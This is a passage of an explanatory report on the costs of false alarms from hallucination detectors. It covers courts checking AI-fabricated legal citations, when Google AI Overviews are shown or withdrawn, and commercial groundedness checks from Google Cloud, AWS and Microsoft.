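A court that is considering a sanction needs much stronger evidence. If punishing an innocent person is 19 times as bad as letting a fake citation go unpunished, the court should be at least 95% sure that the citation is fake. A software flag alone falls far short of that threshold, but a few further checks can meet it. The first two rows of the table assume that 2% of citations are fake and use Opus 4.7's rates on papers. The third assumes that a person searching Westlaw fails to find 99% of the flagged fakes and 3% of the flagged real cases.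 The last assumes that 98% of people who cited a fake can't produce a copy, compared with 2% of people who cited a real case.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the citation is fake |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
| Software flags it | 11% |
| A person cannot find it either | 80% |
| The author cannot produce a copy | 99.5% |

In Washington in 2025, Judge Amit Mehta searched for a suspicious case on Westlaw and in the electronic docket of the court that had supposedly decided it, Law&Crime reports. He then gave the lawyer a deadline to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The lawyer admitted that AI had invented the case, and Mehta imposed no penalty because the response was candid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Spares Attorney Sanctions For ChatGPT Use in F-1 Visa Suit* (2025).

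Such safeguards sometimes protect people who are at fault. In a San Diego case, the defence lawyers admitted that their filings included miscited, non-existent or irrelevant authorities, but the judge refused to sanction them because the other side had not followed the required procedure (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* (2025)). A court that uses a 95% threshold accepts some outcomes like this.

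Courts can be strict once a citation is confirmed to be fake. A federal appeals court held in 2026 that citing even one fake case can be sanctionable (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But the court had first ordered the lawyers to explain how they had checked their citations, and they refused.

The last two rows of the table are less reliable for people without a lawyer. Someone who found a real case through a free website and can't afford Westlaw may be unable to produce an official copy. If 20% of such people failed to produce one, the final probability would fall from 99.5% to about 95%, which is right at the threshold. A court can reduce this risk by searching the commercial databases itself and by asking whether a typing error might explain a failed search. In an Illinois case in Charlotin's database, neither the court nor the defence could find a decision that a self-represented plaintiff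 had cited. The judge warned the plaintiff about sanctions but acknowledged that the problem might have been only a citation error.

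## False alarms in search and answer engines

A search engine has to decide almost at once whether to show an answer that may be wrong, while a court can take weeks to check a suspicious citation. But the search engine can withhold the answer and show ordinary links instead. The most widely seen answers of this kind are Google's AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 2 billion users.

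### Four ways to handle a doubtful answer

Suppose someone asks an answer engine when the town swimming pool opens on Sunday. The engine drafts "The pool opens at 9 a.m.", but its detector flags the time as possibly wrong. The engine can show the answer anyway, soften it to "probably 9 a.m.", mark the sentence as unconfirmed, or show only links. If 9 a.m. is right and the engine shows only links, the user loses perhaps ten seconds, because the pool's website is likely to be the first result.

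The same false alarm does more harm when the user needs a direct answer. Someone who asks by voice while driving can't read a website. Other questions have answers that are spread over several pages or available only in a language the user doesn't read.

On average, users may lose little when an AI overview is missing. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Google says people who use overviews are more satisfied, but gives no figures.

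The links vary in quality. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. On pages with an overview, the first ordinary link averaged 0.78 and the overview's sources 0.74. But over the whole first page, the ordinary links averaged only about 0.62, and half of them led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. A user who finds the answer in the first result therefore loses less from a false alarm than one who has to search further down.

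### One million answers a day

The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that checks a million answers a day, 3% of which are wrong. The last two rows are based on the assumption that a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time. When the detector withholds an answer, right or wrong, the user has to turn to the links instead, which takes 30 seconds if the links are good and four minutes if they are poor.

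| | No detector | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | – | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | – | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong answers shown | 30,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct answers withheld | 0 | 9,700 | 97,000 |
| Share of shown answers that are wrong | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Hours lost, good links | 5,000 | 2,231 | 1,533 |
| Hours lost, poor links | 5,000 | 3,847 | 8,767 |

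The strict threshold is best when the links are good, but it wastes more time than no detector when they are poor. It withholds 96,300 more answers than the lenient threshold to stop 9,000 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer wastes at least 11 times as much time as a search through the links.

An engine can also use both thresholds, withholding the 27,700 most suspect answers and marking the next 96,300 as doubtful. About 9% of the marked answers would be wrong, so most marks would be false alarms, but users could still read the answers.

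People can't review these flags before the user sees the page. At two minutes each, the strict threshold's 124,000 flags would occupy about 500 full-time reviewers, and users would leave before a reviewer finished. Google handles far more queries, an estimated 14 billion a day according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. If one in ten got a generated answer, even the lenient threshold would require about 160,000 reviewers. People can still set rules for whole topics and examine answers after complaints.

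### When Google shows an overview

Google tightened its rules after AI Overviews gave some absurd answers in May 2024. One overview relied on a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?", a question few serious pages discuss. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from that month, Google announced better detection of nonsensical queries and new restrictions on queries where overviews had not been helpful. It also said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news and had refined its rules for health.

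Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) limits overviews to cases where they should add something to the ordinary results and Google has "high confidence" in their quality. Answers about money and health have to meet a higher standard of supporting sources. Google said that AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, would generally show web results when confidence was low.

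Two independent studies got different results for how often overviews appear. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found them on 51.5% of a representative set of real queries in December 2025. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Part of the difference comes from the form of the queries, since 64.7% of questions in the second study produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches.

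The rate at which Google shows AI overviews varies widely across sensitive topics. In Xu and colleagues' sample, overviews appeared on 7.5% of political queries and 26.6% of health queries, the latter about twice the overall rate. Grossman and colleagues found them on 93.8% of a different set of political queries. Google may treat policy questions very differently from searches for politicians' names.

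Neither study measures false alarms. An overview may be missing because Google's system had low confidence in the answer, because it rated the links as sufficient, or because a rule excluded the topic. The user sees the same page in each case. On just seven pages, Xu and colleagues found a hidden message saying that an overview was unavailable.

### Health answers that Google withdrew

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews about normal ranges for liver blood tests after an investigation by *The Guardian*. According to Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health-related AI Overviews as industry goes all in*, the overviews gave many numbers but didn't account for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. A person with liver disease might wrongly conclude that a result was normal and delay follow-up care. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information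 "was not inaccurate".

A medical answer can give a range that is correct for one group of patients but misleads a reader from another. Withdrawing that answer is a false alarm if the standard is literal truth, but correct if the standard is whether the reader could safely use it. The second standard seems better for medical queries, especially since the first-page links are comparatively good. In Xu and colleagues' data, 27% of first-page links for health queries went to social platforms, the smallest share for any topic, compared with 50% overall.

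Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed overviews only for specific phrases. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that slightly reworded queries could still produce them. Blocking exact phrases keeps false alarms low, but it misses rewordings of the same question. Google told the outlet that it doesn't comment on individual removals.

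Google also says that overviews indicate when users should seek expert advice. But *The Guardian* found no such disclaimer when users first saw medical advice, Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and recommends checking the links. This general warning doesn't identify which answers are doubtful. Common Sense Media's 2026 test found that Google gave right and wrong answers with equal confidence.

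In 2026, a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The ruling gives Google a stronger reason to withhold doubtful answers.

### What a strict groundedness check would remove

Many correct Google AI Overviews would fail a strict groundedness check. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on the SimpleQA questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026. It graded the answers with language models and used its own detector, HallOumi, to check whether the linked pages supported them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results, and the last two rows of the table are derived from them.

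| Per 100 answers | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 85 | 91 |
| Correct but not fully supported by the links | 31 | 51 |
| Correct answers left after a strict check | 54 | 40 |

The newer model gave more correct answers, but a gate that withheld every unsupported answer would leave users with fewer correct answers. The correct answers it withheld would be unsupported, but flagging them would be a false alarm if the goal were to catch factual errors.

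In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson rejected Oumi's study because it used one AI to grade another and relied on an old, error-filled benchmark that doesn't reflect real searches. Oumi adjusted its estimates using a hand-verified accuracy rate for the AI judges, which answers part of the first objection. But the benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of hard factual questions that are a poor sample of what people search for. HallOumi may also have misjudged some of the 51 answers.

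Xu and colleagues used more typical queries and checked individual claims. They used a language model to compare 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews with the pages the overviews cited. About 11% of the claims lacked support, mostly because no cited page mentioned them. Only 2.7% of claims contradicted a source.

Removing only the unsupported claims would leave most of the text intact, since 93% of the claims in the median overview were supported. But withholding every overview that contained an unsupported claim would remove 58% of overviews. Some claims would be wrongly flagged even if groundedness were the only test, because the program could not read cited pages on social platforms. If those pages supported every claim in question, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

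### Gemini's double-check

Google has also tried marking sentences. Its Gemini chatbot had a "double-check" button that searched the web for content related to each statement. Google explained in 2024 that a green highlight meant the search had found content likely to be similar, while orange meant it had found either content likely to be different or nothing relevant. No highlight meant the statement was not a factual claim or there was too little information to assess it.

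Like some citation checkers, the button therefore used the same mark for unsupported and contradicted statements. A true statement about an obscure village could turn orange because nobody had written about the village online. Google gave no figures for how often either colour was wrong.

A Google help index from May 2026 still listed Gemini's double-check feature as "View related sources and double-check responses". By October, the help page was titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. It describes a button that opens a list of sources and doesn't mention double-checking, but it has no notice that the feature has ended. A list of sources raises no false alarms, but readers have to do all the checking themselves.

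### Grounding checks sold to companies

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell groundedness checks to companies that run their own search tools and chatbots. The table summarizes their documentation.

| | Google Cloud | AWS | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Support score from 0 to 1 | Scores for grounding and relevance | Yes or no, and the share of text that is ungrounded |
| Threshold | 0.6 by default, for citations | Set by the customer from 0 to 0.99; 0.7 suggested for some uses | No adjustable setting |
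| Below the threshold, or when flagged | The claim gets no citation, and the customer can filter the answer | AWS blocks the answer or only reports the result | The customer decides, with automatic correction as an option |
| Error rates in the guide | None | None | None |

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that takes less than half a second and treats each sentence as one claim. In its example, an answer's first sentence correctly says that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, and its second says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The check gives the second sentence no citation, even though Winslet was in the film, and scores the whole answer 0.54. A company that blocked every answer below 0.6 would also withhold the correct sentence about Cameron. The check exempts phrases such as "Here is what I found", which avoids one common kind of false alarm.

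How often AWS's check raises false alarms depends on which of its two versions a customer uses. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, while Standard allows for these. AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for conversation and reasoning in Standard. If a customer updates the settings without specifying a version, AWS switches the check back to Classic but keeps the same threshold, so it may block many answers it used to pass.

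Another guide, AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, gives an example with thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance, and suggests that a finance company may need a high threshold. None of these scores is a probability of error. Google Cloud's support score, for instance, roughly estimates the share of claims that the sources support. A customer therefore has to test the scores on its own data before choosing a threshold.

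Microsoft's check gives a simple verdict in its fast mode and an explanation in its slower one. It also returns the proportion of the text that is ungrounded, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. A customer could set a limit on that proportion, but one wrong drug dose in a long answer could fall below the limit because it would be a small share of the text.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* also describes automatic correction. In one example, a chatbot gives the current interest rate as 5%, but the source gives 4.5% for July 2024, so the program changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the correction replaces a true statement with an outdated one. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources current, which is essential when the program edits answers without human approval.

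### Breaking news

A true report has the least support when it is new. Suppose a detector requires two independent sources, and a local newspaper reports at 9:10 that a bridge has closed. The detector will flag the report until another outlet confirms it, perhaps at 10:00. It will also flag a false rumour that appears at 9:10. The evidence for the two may look identical at that moment, and lowering the threshold would let both through.

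The links are a good fallback for someone with time to read the newspaper's report, but they are less useful to a driver who needs to know at once whether the bridge is open. The engine could help the driver by softening its answer to "One local newspaper reported at 9:10 that the bridge has closed." The article fully supports that sentence, and the reader can see how little evidence there is.

Older pages can also contradict a true update. Xu and colleagues encountered this problem with weather forecasts. Google had shown temperatures from a live feed, but the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, so their checker marked many of the numbers as unsupported or wrong. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed. In a validation sample, human annotators agreed with all 60 of the checker's adverse verdicts, but they compared the claims with the same saved pages,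 so they could not have noticed when the original number was correct.

Google says that overviews may not appear for breaking stories, and measurements partly support this. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 8.1% of trending queries, compared with 51.5% of queries in their representative set. But in Xu and colleagues' data, the rate rose to 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II Moon launch. Because the launch was planned, many articles about it already existed, which would not be true of an unexpected accident.

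### Rare topics

Rare topics also have few sources, and delaying an answer by an hour doesn't bring more. Google calls searches with little good information "data voids" and says it limits AI Overviews for them. This prevents answers like the one that recommended eating rocks, but it can also block a correct answer about a minor composer documented in only one archive. Citation checkers can similarly raise false alarms about obscure papers.

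An average false positive rate can hide large differences between topics. Suppose that 100,000 of the million daily answers concern rare topics and 8% of those are wrong. If the detector flags 30% of correct answers on rare topics and 1% of the others, it withholds 27,600 correct answers on rare topics and 8,780 on everything else. Rare topics then account for a tenth of the answers but about three quarters of the false alarms. Searches on rare topics also return the poorest links, so each false alarm there does more harm than usual.

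The 30% figure is an assumption, because neither Oumi nor Xu and colleagues separate common topics from rare ones in their results. An operator can test for the problem by comparing the false alarm rate for answers with one available source to the rate for answers with many. If the difference is large, the operator could show single-source answers with a visible attribution and withhold only those that a source contradicts. This policy would still let through some errors from unreliable pages, so it suits questions about composers better than questions about drugs.

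### What operators do not publish

Xu and colleagues note that Google doesn't publish the criteria, thresholds or list of topics that determine when an overview appears. Its public descriptions also omit recall, the false positive rate and the number of answers withheld because of doubt. In 2024, Google said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it takes from web pages, but gave no accuracy rate for either. It also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview produced a policy violation. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, and an ordinary factual error doesn't necessarily violate the policy.

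Outside researchers can't measure Google's false alarms because they can check only the answers it shows, not the ones it withholds. Google could measure them by generating answers for a random sample of searches where its confidence was too low, hiding those answers from users, and having people check them. A company that uses AWS's check can already do something similar by setting it to report without blocking and having people label a sample of the results.
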